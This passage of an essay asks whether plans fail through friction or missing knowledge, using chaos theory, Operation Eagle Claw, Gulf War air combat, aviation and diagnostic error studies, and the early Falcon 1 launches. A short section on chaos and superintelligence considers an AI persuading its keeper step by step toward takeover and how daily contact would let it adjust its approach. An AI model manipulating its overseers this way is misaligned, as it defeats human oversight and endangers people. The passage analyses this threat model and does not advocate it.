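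Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, followed this up by interviewing 40 of the families. They divide prediction error into learning error, which a better method or more cases would reduce, and irreducible error, which would remain even with the best possible use of the survey data. Irreducible error includes the effects of both an accident after the last questionnaire and a helpful relative whom the questionnaire never asked about. The difference matters to a planner, because no one could have known about the accident, but a planner who could have asked about the relative had a knowledge gap.

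### Whether chaos limits a superintelligence

Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that chaos limits what even a superintelligence could do. They define a superintelligence as a system with any amount of intelligence and computing power that is still subject to the laws of physics. Skill at many tasks, they argue, depends on predicting what will happen, and when the relevant system is chaotic, no amount of thought makes up for imperfect measurement. The best possible performance at such tasks may therefore not be far above ours, contrary to the common assumption that a superintelligence would vastly outperform humans at practically everything.

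They think a chaotic system can still be predictable in some ways. Its averages are often predictable, as climate records show for the weather, and a superintelligence might find patterns that people have missed. But sometimes the averages shift unpredictably or depend on how the system started.

Parts of the human brain can behave chaotically. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (AI Impacts, 2023) estimates that chaos in neurons would make even a near-perfect simulation of a brain go wrong in its details in about a second. As an example of a plan that no intelligence could calculate in advance, it describes an AI that says something to its keeper, which slightly changes the keeper's tone of voice with the next person he meets, and so on until factories exist that can kill everyone. Such a plan does seem impossible to calculate, but few people's worries about AI depend on one.

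Heninger and Johnson claim only that chaos diminishes the returns to intelligence. The usual first objection, that chaos would also prevent people from planning and yet they build dams and fly to the moon, therefore doesn't refute them. But to show that a superintelligence would gain little, they would need to show that people have already found most of the regularities worth finding. Weather, the textbook chaotic system, is a poor example for them. AI models trained on a few decades of records now beat the best physics-based models on many measures, which shows that people had left a good deal of useful regularity undiscovered.

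AI Impacts similarly accepts that long horizons shrink the advantage of intelligence, but doubts that they shrink it to almost nothing. It is responding to Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, who think that people using narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence over long periods. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists scored higher on cognitive tests than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives, whose work involves planning further ahead. AI Impacts replies that charisma might explain the difference, if leaders need it and have to trade some intelligence for it.

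A second objection is that a planner can choose plans that don't need the impossible prediction. Heninger's own account of pinball supports this. Professional players catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, so the ball spends little time where its motion is chaotic and they don't have to foresee a dozen bounces. Similarly, suppose a convoy has to cross a ford three weeks from now, and the ford is too deep on 30% of days. If the date is fixed, the plan fails 30% of the time. If the convoy can cross on any of five days, and the days are independent, the plan fails only 0.24% of the time. Wet days tend to cluster, so the real figure would be higher, but waiting still removes most of the need for a forecast.

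Avoidance works only if the planner has a choice. A convoy carrying medicine may not have five days to spare. An opponent can also force a planner back into an unpredictable situation, for example by attacking on a random date. Heninger suspects that pinball designers do something similar when they make a ramp release extra balls after a few uses. How much chaos limits a planner therefore depends on how many other ways there are to reach the goal, which can't be determined from the growth rate of errors.

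The strongest reply to Heninger and Johnson is that control can replace prediction. Each bounce multiplies the error in the ball's position by about five, so a player who can see the ball and nudge it after every bounce can keep the error below 2 cm by correcting the position to within 4 mm each time. The ball can then keep bouncing between the disks indefinitely, although nobody could predict its path from the start. Sensitivity even helps the player, because a small nudge makes a large difference two or three bounces later.

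Control still requires some prediction, but only as far as the next correction. If the player can intervene only every third bounce, the correction has to be accurate to 0.16 mm. If the player can intervene only every twelfth bounce, it has to be accurate to less than the width of an atom. Reacting faster therefore greatly reduces the accuracy needed. At a metre a second, the ball may bounce 20 times a second. A person who takes a fifth of a second to react is four bounces behind and would have to place the ball to within 0.03 mm. Even a simple machine can manage if it reacts within a single bounce, because it only has to place the ball to within a few millimetres.

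The pinball player also has to be able to reach the ball, which in a real machine is under glass. AI Impacts notes that people can partly control the weather by seeding clouds, but that steering it would mean adjusting what they did every day. They would also need enough aircraft and measurements in the right places. A butterfly's wingbeat may be enough to change where a storm goes, but nobody could use it to steer the storm without being able to calculate its effect.

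The same conditions apply to influencing people. An AI that speaks to its keeper once and then loses contact has to rely on what it can foresee at that moment. If it talks to him every day, it can see how he reacts and try something else, without simulating his brain. But it depends on keeping that access, and every conversation is another chance for him to become suspicious. Other people can make corrections too. A colleague who notices the keeper behaving oddly can talk to him the same afternoon, and may undo weeks of persuasion without being especially intelligent.

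## What military operations show about the two causes

A force on a secret raid has few chances to correct its course once it has set out. On the evening of 24 April 1980, eight American helicopters left the aircraft carrier *Nimitz* to rescue the hostages Iranian militants had taken at the American embassy in Tehran the previous November. Operation Eagle Claw ended that night in the desert, well short of the city. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Rescue Mission Report* (1980) reviews what went wrong, based on an examination by six senior officers under Admiral James Holloway, none of whom had taken part in the operation.

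### Eight helicopters over Iran

The helicopters had to fly nearly 600 nautical miles, in the dark and at low altitude, to a refuelling site called Desert One, where transport planes would meet them with fuel and the rescue force. The commander had decided that the mission could continue only if at least six working helicopters reached Desert One, so it could lose no more than two.

The 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran lost the use of three of its eight helicopters. About two hours after take-off, the crew of Helicopter 6 saw a warning of a possible rotor blade failure, landed, confirmed it and abandoned the aircraft. An hour later the formation flew into a cloud of suspended dust, and then into a thicker one. Helicopter 5 lost several flight instruments in the dust, and its pilot turned back to the carrier. Helicopter 2 reached Desert One with a failed hydraulic pump that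 nobody could repair before daylight. With five helicopters left, the commander recommended aborting the mission, and President Carter agreed. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter hit one of the transport planes, and eight men died.

The formula for the convoy of lorries gives the chance that at least six helicopters would be usable at Desert One, if each one's luck was independent of the others':

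| Chance that each helicopter is usable | Eight sent | Ten sent |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 96% | 99.8% |
| 75% | 68% | 92% |

A force of eight helicopters would lose three or more about 4% of the time if each were 90% reliable, and 32% of the time if each were 75% reliable. One night is too little evidence to establish the actual rate, but it counts against 90%.

The reliability rate also determines whether two more helicopters were worth sending. Extra aircraft would have made discovery more likely, and captors with any warning could have moved or killed the hostages. Sending ten helicopters instead of eight is worthwhile only if the added risk of discovery is below about 4% at 90% reliability, or about 26% at 75% reliability.

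The planners had looked at 18 months of records for this type of helicopter and thought sending eight was an acceptable risk. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, a planner unconcerned with secrecy would have wanted at least ten, and up to twelve based on peacetime figures. The carrier had room for a few more, and the fuel at Desert One would have supported at least ten. But the reviewers admitted that anyone who investigates a failure like this will gather new data to show why eight was too few. The planners may have misjudged the failure rate, or judged it well and been unlucky.

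The warning in Helicopter 6 combined a breakdown with a missing fact. The rotor blades contain pressurised nitrogen, and the warning means that some may have leaked. A crack in the blade can cause a leak, but so can a bad valve or seal. Related helicopters had suffered 31 cracks, three of which led to crashes. This model had never had one in more than 38,000 flying hours, and when the Navy inspected 43 of its blades after warnings, it found no cracks. (If one warning in 20 did come from a crack, 43 inspections would still find none about 11% of the time.)

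A cracked blade also takes time to break. The manufacturer estimated about 27 hours at 120 knots, roughly the speed of the flight. The Air Force let crews fly for up to five hours after a warning at 130 knots or less. Desert One was about three hours away, though the helicopter would then have had another leg to fly. The same warning had come up in training, so somebody could have collected these facts for the crews. The leak would still have happened in the replay, but a better-informed crew might have flown on.

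Helicopter 5 turned back after an instrument failure, about 25 minutes before it would have left the dust. Its pilot later said he would probably have continued if he had known the air was clear ahead. The crew of the leading transport plane knew, but the force was keeping strict radio silence and nobody told him. At Desert One he could also have taken replacement equipment from the helicopter that had broken down. The instrument failure was friction, but his decision to turn back seems to have come from missing knowledge.

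The dust is harder to classify as friction or missing knowledge. That night's forecast did not predict it, but a table in the plan's weather annex showed how often suspended dust occurred in each place and month. The pilots said that nobody had warned them about it. For secrecy, the forecasters had little or no direct contact with the crews, and an intelligence officer passed on what he thought the crews needed. Nobody could have predicted from the table that there would be dust on 24 April, but the planners might have seen in it a reason to send a transport plane ahead to look, or to have one lead the helicopters through. The reviewers thought that Helicopter 5 would most likely have reached Desert One if a plane had led it.

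Helicopter 2 comes closest to pure friction. A cracked nut let the hydraulic fluid leak out, and the pump failed. A spare pump would not have saved the mission, because the crew would also have had to flush the whole system.

In the replay, Helicopter 2 still breaks down, but Helicopter 5 probably arrives and Helicopter 6 may too, which gives the commander six or seven helicopters. Better knowledge would probably have prevented the abort. More reliable machinery would also have prevented it, since any one of these three helicopters would have been enough. As with the convoy and the broken bridge, the shares for the two causes add up to more than 100%.

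That still would not have rescued anyone. The dust had made the helicopters 50 to 85 minutes late, and the plan allowed only an hour for delays. The reviewers thought the delay alone might have justified turning back, and that nobody could usefully estimate the odds that the assault on the embassy would succeed.

A New Zealand newspaper reported the review under the headline *'Bad luck' foiled rescue attempt* (1980). Bad luck fairly describes the cracked nut, but not the lack of facts that others in the force already had. In *Fifty Shades of Friction*, a study of American B-52 crews in the Vietnam War, Clodfelter (2016) argues that leaders' decisions before take-off cause some of the friction crews meet. Eagle Claw supports this, since secrecy separated the forecasters from the pilots, silenced the radios and ruled out a full rehearsal. But secrecy also kept the Iranians from discovering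 the operation until the force had left.

### Cloud and confusion in the Gulf War

The planners of the 1991 Gulf War had far more aircraft and much less need to hide them, but their plans went wrong too, partly because Iraq had hidden its nuclear sites and partly because of the weather. Watts reports that low cloud over Baghdad spoiled more than half of the planned strikes by F-117 stealth aircraft on the second and third nights. On 25 February, bad weather stopped all F-117 flights. Buster Glosson, the coalition's head air planner, called weather his "number-one problem".

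More knowledge would have helped Glosson only a little. A perfect forecast would have let him send the F-117s to clearer places or wait for a better night, but their laser-guided bombs would still have needed a clear view of Baghdad. Satellite-guided bombs could do more, and Watts expected them to ease the problem as long as an enemy could not interfere with the satellite signal.

The problems in the ground offensive had a wider mix of causes. General Schwarzkopf wanted to destroy the Republican Guard, an important part of Iraq's army, before it could get away. The Marines were to attack towards Kuwait City and hold the Iraqis' attention while two Army corps swung round from the west. But the Marines had learned from an earlier battle what the Iraqis were capable of, and planned to reach the city within three days. The Army still allowed seven to ten days for its part, so the Marines were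 likely to drive the Iraqis out before the Army could trap them.

On the first morning, 24 February, Schwarzkopf heard that the Iraqis were blowing things up in Kuwait City, which suggested that they were about to leave. He brought the Army's main attack forward to that afternoon. At nightfall Frederick Franks, who commanded VII Corps, consulted his division commanders and halted until morning. According to Watts, Schwarzkopf did not intend this halt. The Iraqis began a general withdrawal the following night, though important coalition commanders had expected them to stand and fight. By the fourth day, Schwarzkopf did not know where his leading units were. When the fighting stopped, Iraqi forces still had about 840 tanks outside coalition control, at least 365 of them from the Republican Guard.

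Watts counts all of this as friction. Under the narrower definition, the mismatched timetables were either a knowledge gap or a planning error, because both timetables were in the coalition's own plans before the attack. The Iraqi withdrawal was friction if the Iraqis had not yet decided on it when the coalition made its plans. Franks's halt fits Bungay's alignment gap. A clearer order might have prevented it, but Schwarzkopf could hardly have learned beforehand that Franks would stop.

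### Aircrews who never saw their attackers

Watts has better numbers for air combat, where analysts have reconstructed many fights. They examined 112 decisive engagements over Southeast Asia between December 1971 and January 1973, in which North Vietnam lost 75 aircraft and the United States lost 37. In 67 cases the crew apparently never knew they were under attack, and in another 24 they found out too late to defend themselves. Those 91 cases make up 81% of the losses.

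Watts attributes them to poor situation awareness. A crew with good situation awareness has an accurate picture of who is where, what they are doing and what they will do next. He treats poor situation awareness as a form of friction, which fits Clausewitz's wide concept. By the narrower definition, most of the 81% looks like missing knowledge, because the attacker was already there, another crew or a radar controller might have seen him, and a pilot who knew about him would have turned away.

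Whether an ambush counts as friction or missing knowledge depends on whose plan we are judging. The officer who planned the day's flights had no way to learn where each enemy fighter would be at noon, so for him an ambush was friction. For the pilot choosing his next turn, it was a knowledge gap if he or someone who could warn him could have spotted the attacker in time.

The 81% also does not show how many aircraft a warning would have saved, because it leaves out crews who were attacked and escaped. Suppose there had been 400 attacks, half of them on crews who knew in time. Then 91 of the 200 unaware crews would have been shot down (46%), against 21 of the 200 aware crews (11%). Warning every crew would have cut losses from 112 to 42 (63%). But if 81% of all attacked crews were unaware, including those who escaped, then both groups were equally likely to be shot down, and awareness made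 no difference.

Trials are more informative because they include the survivors. In the late 1970s, American crews flew two large series of mock fights over a range in Nevada, with F-14s and F-15s on one side and smaller F-5s standing in for Soviet-built MiG-21s on the other. In the series that compared missiles, the advantages of better equipment tended to disappear as opponents adapted. In the other series, interactions between the participants affected the results five times as much as variables such as the number of aircraft on each side. One practice fight of four against four ended after 1 minute and 52 seconds with all eight aircraft "shot down".

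Pilots in those trials had to identify their targets by eye before firing, which limited their use of long-range missiles. A later test, begun in 1981, ran more than 1,200 engagements in simulators. In many of them, one side could fire a new radar-guided missile from beyond visual range. Better equipment improved that side's results overall, but situation awareness was still the most important single factor in who won.

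Situation awareness requires fast thinking as well as facts. A pilot has to work out within seconds what the other aircraft will do, sometimes while turning hard enough to feel nine times his normal weight. Billy Sparks, a combat veteran who worked on these trials, could not recall either side ever dividing up its targets perfectly in a fight of four against four or larger. A pilot who could reason faster might therefore do better even with the same radar.

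The best evidence comes from a trial in 1993–94 that changed what pilots knew and kept most other things the same. A squadron flew F-15s with a JTIDS data link, which showed each pilot where friendly and hostile aircraft were and which targets his colleagues had chosen. Their opponents used essentially the same mix of F-15s and radar planes that had shot down 28 Iraqi fighters in the Gulf War without a loss. The squadron with the link won by a loss ratio of at least four to one. If the sides would otherwise have been even, the link cut the squadron's share of the losses from a half to a fifth or less.

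This is about as close to a real replay as military evidence gets. The pilots still had to fly and shoot, and their equipment could still fail, but sharing what somebody in the group already knew prevented many of their losses. (The link also did some of the pilots' thinking for them, so not all the credit belongs to the facts.)

### Whether sensors would lift the fog of war

In the 1990s, some American officers hoped technology would do for a whole battlefield what the data link did for a few F-15s. Admiral William Owens thought connecting mostly existing sensors and weapons could let a commander track most or all of the important military objects in an area about 200 nautical miles across. He said this might lift the "fog of war". Enthusiasts called the expected change a revolution in military affairs.

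Watts doubts this because sensors would not remove the three sources of friction on his shorter list: human limits, scattered information and nonlinearity. More data may simply confuse people under stress. Networks also give an enemy new ways to deceive their users, and the side with the better data link loses its advantage once the other side gets one too. Watts concludes that the difference between the two sides' friction matters in combat, not the amount either side suffers.

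These are good arguments against anyone who thinks friction will disappear. But Watts also believes it will remain about as large as before, and his evidence for this is much weaker. He compares the Gulf War with the German conquest of France in 1940. In both, the winners acted much faster than the losers could respond, but let part of the beaten army escape. In France, some 338,000 Allied troops escaped from Dunkirk. Watts chose the two campaigns because they were alike, and admits he has no precise measure of friction in either.

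His point about a matching data link is about who wins, not how much each side knows. If both groups of F-15s had the link, each might again win about half of its fights, but every pilot would know more than before. A planner whose opponent does not improve keeps the whole benefit.

Later writers have mostly sided with Watts. According to a retrospective in Military Strategy Magazine, many people find the supposed revolution rather mundane thirty years on. Hughes (2020), in *Fog, Friction, and Thinking Machines*, predicts that the fog of war will remain and that AI may thicken it. Gardner expects technology to reduce some kinds of friction and add others, and thinks that some will remain as long as people take part in war. That seems right, but it leaves open whether technology will remove more friction than it adds.

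The war in Ukraine provides examples of both causes. Drones let soldiers see ground that they once had to send a patrol to inspect. But jamming routinely cuts the radio links to drones and disrupts satellite navigation, according to *Emerging Technologies And The Enduring Principles Of War In European Officer Education*. Watts foresaw this weakness in satellite-guided bombs. Both sides have responded with drones controlled through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming does not affect, and with drones that can do more by themselves.

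Another article, *1+1 ≠ 2*, uses the term "digital friction" for the strain on armies that rely too heavily on networks. Some of this strain comes from missing knowledge, since a commander who knows where the enemy is jamming can send a cable-controlled drone there. The rest would trouble even a well-informed commander. The U.S. Army's *Masters of Friction* warns that technology often fails in such conditions just when soldiers most need it, and recommends combining automated sensors with skilled human observers.

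### Facts that did not reach the right person

Information was often missing in these operations because one part of a force had not passed it to another. In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch look for the causes of military failure in the organisation rather than in one incompetent general. They distinguish failures to learn, to anticipate and to adapt.

Their example of a failure to learn is the US Navy in 1942, when German submarines sank many merchant ships off the American coast. The British had more than two years' experience of organising a defence against submarines, but the Americans were slow to copy their methods. The surprise attack on Israel in October 1973 is an example of a failure to anticipate. At Suvla Bay in 1915, British troops failed to adapt when they landed against weak opposition but did not push inland before Ottoman reinforcements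 arrived. France failed in all three ways in 1940.

Failures to learn are usually knowledge gaps, because the lesson was available. Failures to anticipate can come from knowledge gaps or from bad reasoning about known facts. Failures to adapt usually follow an unexpected event, so friction causes the initial problem and a poor response makes it worse. Eagle Claw had elements of all three. Nobody followed up the blade warning in training, the planners made no provision for dust, and the crews kept radio silence even after the formation had broken up.

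Secrecy did similar damage on a much larger scale when Russia attacked Kyiv in February 2022. In *Preliminary Lessons in Conventional Warfighting from Russia's Invasion of Ukraine*, Zabrodskyi, Watling and colleagues (2022) describe a successful deception that gave the Russians a twelve-to-one advantage in troops north of the city. But the Russians had also hidden the plan from their own army, so tactical units received their orders only hours before crossing the border and were not ready to carry them out. The plan also relied on speed and had no alternative if the advance was too slow.

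The Russian units did not know what was coming because their own headquarters had not told them. Correcting this would have required telling thousands of people, some of whom might have told the Ukrainians. The lack of an alternative was a planning error, which a better planner could have corrected while writing the plan.

### How the choice of cases affects the answer

A single raid can make either cause look dominant. In November 1970, American troops flew deep into North Vietnam to free prisoners from a camp at Son Tay. They landed, searched the camp and escaped, but the North Vietnamese had moved the prisoners months earlier. The troops had carried out the raid well, and it failed because of one missing fact. Someone who studied only Son Tay would conclude that planners need better intelligence, rather than the better hydraulics they would recommend after studying only Helicopter 2.

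Investigators' aims also affect their conclusions. Holloway's group chose decisions for which it could suggest a better alternative, so it was likely to find mistakes that knowledge or planning could have prevented. Watts set out to show that friction persists, and he counts bad information as friction. Both accounts can be factually accurate and still leave readers with opposite impressions of why plans fail.

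Studies of failure also tend to leave out the successes. Suppose 100 raiding parties keep radio silence and ten fail. An investigator who looks only at those ten will find radio silence in every case, and may conclude that the parties failed because it kept them uninformed. But many of the other 90 may have succeeded because nobody overheard them.

Larger samples do not help if they mix the two causes. The Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* describes how the military historian Trevor Dupuy tried to measure friction from casualty records. On average, soldiers in a company of 200 are about seven times as exposed to enemy fire as those in an army group of 100,000, but in intensive combat the company's casualty rate can be 70 times as high. Dupuy attributed the remaining factor of ten to friction, which he thought accumulates in larger forces and makes their weapons less deadly.

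The factor of ten could come from almost any other difference between a company in heavy fighting and an army group, including how much each side knows about the other. Dupuy found a steady pattern in earlier wars too, but that does not show what caused it.

Individual cases can show that a cause is real and how it works, and the F-15 trial gives a rough estimate of the size of one effect. But we can't tell from this evidence which cause ruins more military plans. To find out, researchers would have to examine every operation of a certain kind, including the successful ones, and ask what each planner could have known and would have done differently.

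## What accident, diagnosis and launch records show

Investigators in aviation and medicine have come closer to a study of that kind than military historians have. They have classified hundreds of failures, usually by the type of error someone made. Many of their categories come from the psychologist James Reason, who sorted errors by what the person had meant to do.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

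Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, first sorts errors by whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the person made a slip or a lapse. A doctor who means to prescribe 0.5 milligrams and writes 5 has made a slip, and a nurse who forgets a dose until it is late has made a lapse. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve their aim, the plan was probably wrong, and Reason calls the error a mistake. A junior doctor makes a mistake by prescribing the usual dose of an antibiotic to a patient with bad kidneys, not knowing that such patients need less.

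Slips and lapses are execution errors, so they count as friction. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, and six people died. The driver told the inquest that it had not been in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. He almost certainly knew it, but habit had taken over, which according to Reason happens in about 40% of absent-minded slips.

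Mistakes are planning errors, and they match missing knowledge less closely. Reason divides them by whether the person was following a rule. A family doctor who mistakes a child's meningitis for flu during a flu epidemic has made a rule-based mistake, by misapplying a rule that usually works. The junior doctor's mistake was knowledge-based because he or she had no rule for kidney patients. A knowledge-based mistake need not involve a knowledge gap, since someone in an entirely new situation may have had no way to find the answer beforehand. But the family doctor may well have had a knowledge gap, if a closer examination would have revealed the meningitis.

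SKYbrary's *Human Error Types* (2024), an article on an aviation safety website, classes 61% of errors as skill-based, meaning slips and lapses in practised, nearly automatic actions, 27% as rule-based and 11% as knowledge-based. People perform routine actions far more often than they solve new problems, so the large skill-based share doesn't show that execution is the main problem. Reason's *Human Error* (1990) points out that skill-based errors can be numerous and still be a small proportion of the opportunities to make one. Errors in solving problems are fewer, but each attempt is more likely to produce one.

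Suppose a mechanic performs 1,000 routine actions a week and gets one in 500 wrong. The mechanic also faces ten unfamiliar problems a week and gets one in ten wrong. Two of the week's three errors then occur in routine actions, although the mechanic is 50 times as likely to get an unfamiliar problem wrong.

The same pattern appears in real workshops. For *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance* (2002), Australian researchers collected 99 errors from 72 aircraft mechanics and observed 25 mechanics at work to see how many opportunities the job gave for each type of error. After adjusting for those opportunities, they found that skill-based work was the most reliable and knowledge-based work the least.

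People also notice their slips more easily than their mistakes. Someone who presses the wrong switch usually gets some sign of it at once, but a bad plan can seem to be going well for a long time. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Reason's warning that people may disagree about a mistake even after they detect it. SKYbrary estimates that people detect and correct about 70% of skill-based errors, 50% of rule-based errors and 25% of knowledge-based errors. If we apply those rates to SKYbrary's figures for how common each type is, mistakes (the rule-based and knowledge-based errors) make up 38% of all errors but 54% of uncorrected ones.

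### Airline and commuter accidents

Accident records contain only errors that nobody corrected in time. *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues, 2006) studied American accidents from 1990 to 2002, using a classification that Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann had built on Reason's work. The classification separates skill-based errors from decision errors, in which the crew does what it intended but the plan doesn't suit the situation. It also has categories for perceptual errors, such as misjudging height at night, and for violations, in which the crew knowingly breaks a rule.

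| Accidents with at least one | Airlines (181 accidents) | Commuter and air taxi (839) | All (1,020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based error | 42.5% | 59.5% | 56.5% |
| Decision error | 39.2% | 36.1% | 36.7% |
| Violation | 17.1% | 24.4% | 23.1% |
| Perceptual error | 5.5% | 6.7% | 6.5% |

The percentages add up to more than 100% because one accident can involve several errors. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) found the same order in Australian accidents.

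In the overall figures, more accidents involved execution errors than planning errors, but nearly all of the difference comes from commuter and air taxi flights. Among the airline accidents, 77 involved a skill-based error and 71 a decision error, a difference too small to mean much. Airline crews presumably have the most practised routines, so if practice left mainly execution errors behind, the gap should have been widest among them.

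The ranking of error types also depends on whether violations count as planning errors. The most common violation in poor visibility was deliberately flying into cloud or bad weather under visual flight rules, which require the pilot to see where he is going. That looks like a planning error, because the pilot chose the wrong thing to do. Decision errors appeared in 374 accidents and violations in 236, so between 374 and 610 accidents involved at least one of them, compared with 576 for skill-based errors. In commuter flying, the odds that an accident involved a violation were about three times as high for fatal accidents as for nonfatal ones.

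Not every skill-based error is a slip. The category also includes how well a pilot handles the aircraft, and in clear conditions the most common skill-based error on commuter flights was failing to compensate properly for the wind. Some of those pilots may have been flying as well as they knew how. If more training would have helped them do better, they lacked something they could have learned before take-off, even if not from a briefing.

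Six flying instructors with about 16 hours of training in the scheme classified the accidents. At least two of them examined each accident independently, and they agreed on more than 85% of the causal factors before settling their differences. Four human factors specialists then reviewed the results and changed fewer than 5%. Some of the instructors' agreement was due to chance, since coders who assigned the four types of error at random, in proportion to the totals above, would agree about a third of the time. The agreement is still fairly good, but the instructors could have read the reports in the same way even if the causes given in the reports were wrong.

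The instructors could classify only the causes the National Transportation Safety Board had named. Inadequate procedures and similar faults in how a company ran its operations appeared in only 5% of accidents, and poor supervision in fewer still. Shappell and colleagues say that investigators often miss such influences. If a company knew of a hazard but never told its crews, and the report mentions only the pilot's clumsy landing, a knowledge gap is counted as an execution error.

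The study also leaves out a great deal of friction. It excludes accidents whose causes investigators could not determine, and the third of the remaining 1,516 that involved no error by the crew or their supervisors. Many accidents in that third probably came from breakdowns or weather. If we include them, skill-based errors appear in 38% of the 1,516 accidents and decision errors in 25%.

### One hundred wrong diagnoses

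Diagnosis is also practised work, but doctors do it mainly by reasoning, and their errors are quite different from pilots' errors. *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) examined 100 errors found through autopsies, hospital quality checks and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers read the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors.

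The researchers attributed seven of the 100 cases entirely to "no-fault" causes, such as a disease that appears in an unusual form. System-related factors, such as poor procedures or communication, contributed to 65 cases, and cognitive factors, meaning faults in the doctor's perception or reasoning, contributed to 74. Each of the other 93 cases had at least one of these two types of factor, so 46 must have had both. The researchers counted 548 factors in those 93 cases, almost six per case, a pattern that resembles the interacting small faults Perrow described at Three Mile Island.

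The most common cause of diagnostic error, according to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, was settling on an initial diagnosis without considering reasonable alternatives. Faulty or inadequate knowledge was uncommon.

This finding is about general medical knowledge, so it does not show that missing knowledge hardly matters in diagnosis. The doctors usually knew that the disease existed and what it looked like, but not that this particular patient had it. If a test that nobody ordered would have shown this, the doctor had a knowledge gap by the definition used here, even though poor reasoning caused it. The doctor would also have a knowledge gap if a laboratory result existed but never reached the ward, although Graber and colleagues would count that as a system-related factor.

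In the replay, many of the 93 cases would therefore probably turn out better. Often the original doctor would need only the test result, not more intelligence, though a cleverer doctor might have thought to order the test. Some of the seven no-fault cases would probably go wrong under any doctor, because of what Gorovitz and MacIntyre called necessary fallibility.

We can't infer from this that planning errors outnumber execution errors in medicine generally. The sample included only wrong diagnoses that someone noticed, so it left out execution errors such as a surgeon's slip with a scalpel or a nurse's late dose. The reviewers also knew the correct diagnosis, which must have made the alternatives look more obvious than they had seemed at the bedside.

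A later and larger study, *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009), collected 583 errors by asking doctors, at 20 hospital lectures and by post, to describe missed or delayed diagnoses. This method has its own selection problem, because doctors are more likely to remember striking cases and may never hear about a patient who got the right diagnosis somewhere else. Such a collection is useful for learning how diagnoses go wrong, but less so for estimating how common each cause is.

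### The first three Falcon 1 launches

A new rocket has no long flight record to learn from. *First flight success isn't the whole story* (Hill, 2006) discusses a list on which only slightly more than half of rockets succeeded on their first launch. Hill objects that the list mixes rockets developed from scratch with derivatives of earlier vehicles, which presumably have fewer undiscovered problems.

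SpaceX developed its small Falcon 1 rocket from scratch and launched it from Omelek Island in the Pacific. The first three launches failed. If each launch had had an even chance of success, three straight failures would happen one time in eight. SpaceX and its government sponsors explained the failures in enough detail for us to ask whether analysis or a ground test could have revealed each fault, or only a flight could.

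SpaceX's first rocket took off on 24 March 2006 and lost its engine after 34 seconds because of a fuel fire. Elon Musk, the company's founder, at first thought technicians had loosened a pipe fitting the day before and forgotten to tighten it. But the review board found that a small aluminium nut had cracked because of corrosion below its surface. Berger's *Falcon 1 Failure Traced to a Busted Nut* (2006) reports that the nut was intact at an inspection the day before launch, and that its lock wire was still attached when investigators recovered it. Musk called the break "a stroke of unbelievably bad luck".

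That seems only partly right, because SpaceX could have recognised the danger even if nobody could have known that this nut would crack that night. The rocket had spent about three months in a hangar without climate control, on a hot and humid island, and had stood outside during several countdowns. The nut also touched a stainless steel fitting, and engineers have long known that aluminium can corrode in contact with steel. SpaceX could have identified the risk through analysis, and could have left sample nuts on the island for three months and then tested them. The remedy, stainless steel nuts, was cheaper than the original part.

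According to SpaceDaily's *DARPA Clears Falcon 1 For Next Launch Attempt* (2006), the board's evidence included unusually low pressure in the fuel line near the nut. Fuel had leaked onto the engine before ignition, so a computer that checked this reading might have stopped the countdown. SpaceX improved its monitoring and automated more of the countdown. On the next launch day, software halted the first attempt half a second before lift-off because engine pressure was about 0.5% below the permitted minimum. The rocket flew 70 minutes later.

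That second flight, on 20 March 2007, reached an altitude of 289 km but not orbital speed. Liquid oxygen began to slosh in the upper stage's tank, and the motion interacted with the system that steers the engine. The stage started to corkscrew, until its roll moved the propellants away from the engine inlet. According to NASASpaceflight's *Falcon I flight* (2007), SpaceX had simulated sloshing before the flight, and in the simulations the control system damped it out. But the simulations had left out a knock to the upper stage's nozzle when the two stages separated.

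Better analysis could probably have found this fault, since SpaceX already had the simulation and needed only to add the knock. A ground test of the separation might have shown that the nozzle could be hit, but the movement of liquid in a tank during flight would be hard to reproduce in such a test. Hindsight makes the omission look more obvious than it was. SpaceRef's *SpaceX Demo Flight 2 Flight Review Update* (2007) lists eight anomalies, only one of which kept the rocket from orbit. Before the flight, the engineers had to worry about all eight and many others that never happened.

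On 2 August 2008 the third rocket's first stage flew well, separated and then ran into the second stage. SpaceX had fitted a new engine cooled by fuel running through channels around it. Universe Today quotes Musk's explanation that, after shutdown, fuel left in these channels combined with a little remaining oxygen and produced just enough thrust to overcome the mechanism that pushed the stages apart. SpaceX had allowed 1.5 seconds between shutdown and separation. *SpaceX Determines Cause of Falcon 1 Launch Failure* (Cowing, 2008) reports that Musk blamed a design error, not production or quality control.

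SpaceX had tested the engine only at sea level. According to The Space Review, the leftover thrust was hard to measure there because the pressure inside the engine was lower than that of the surrounding air. A test in a vacuum chamber might have revealed it. The engineers might also have learned of the risk by reading, since Atlas and Thor rockets had suffered the same kind of collision about 40 years earlier, according to another article in The Space Review. Satellite Today's *SpaceX* (2008) reports Musk's remark that a longer gap would have easily fixed the problem, so the engineers did not need to know the exact thrust to prevent the collision.

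All three faults could apparently have been found without a flight. They look more like missing knowledge than friction, although the corroded nut involved both. Even so, SpaceX was not necessarily wrong to fly before it had found them all. The second flight carried instruments and no satellite, and SpaceX planned it mainly as a test. If a launch is cheap enough, flying may be a sensible way to find out which of many worries are justified.

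Flights reveal multiple faults slowly, though, because an early failure hides any later ones. The first rocket failed before its upper stage came into use, so the flight could not show how that stage behaved. The third rocket's fault was introduced with an engine that the first two did not have. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Tale of Falcon 1*, a review board then examined how SpaceX prepared its launches and recommended significant changes. The fourth launch put a dummy payload into orbit.

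### First attempts and routine work

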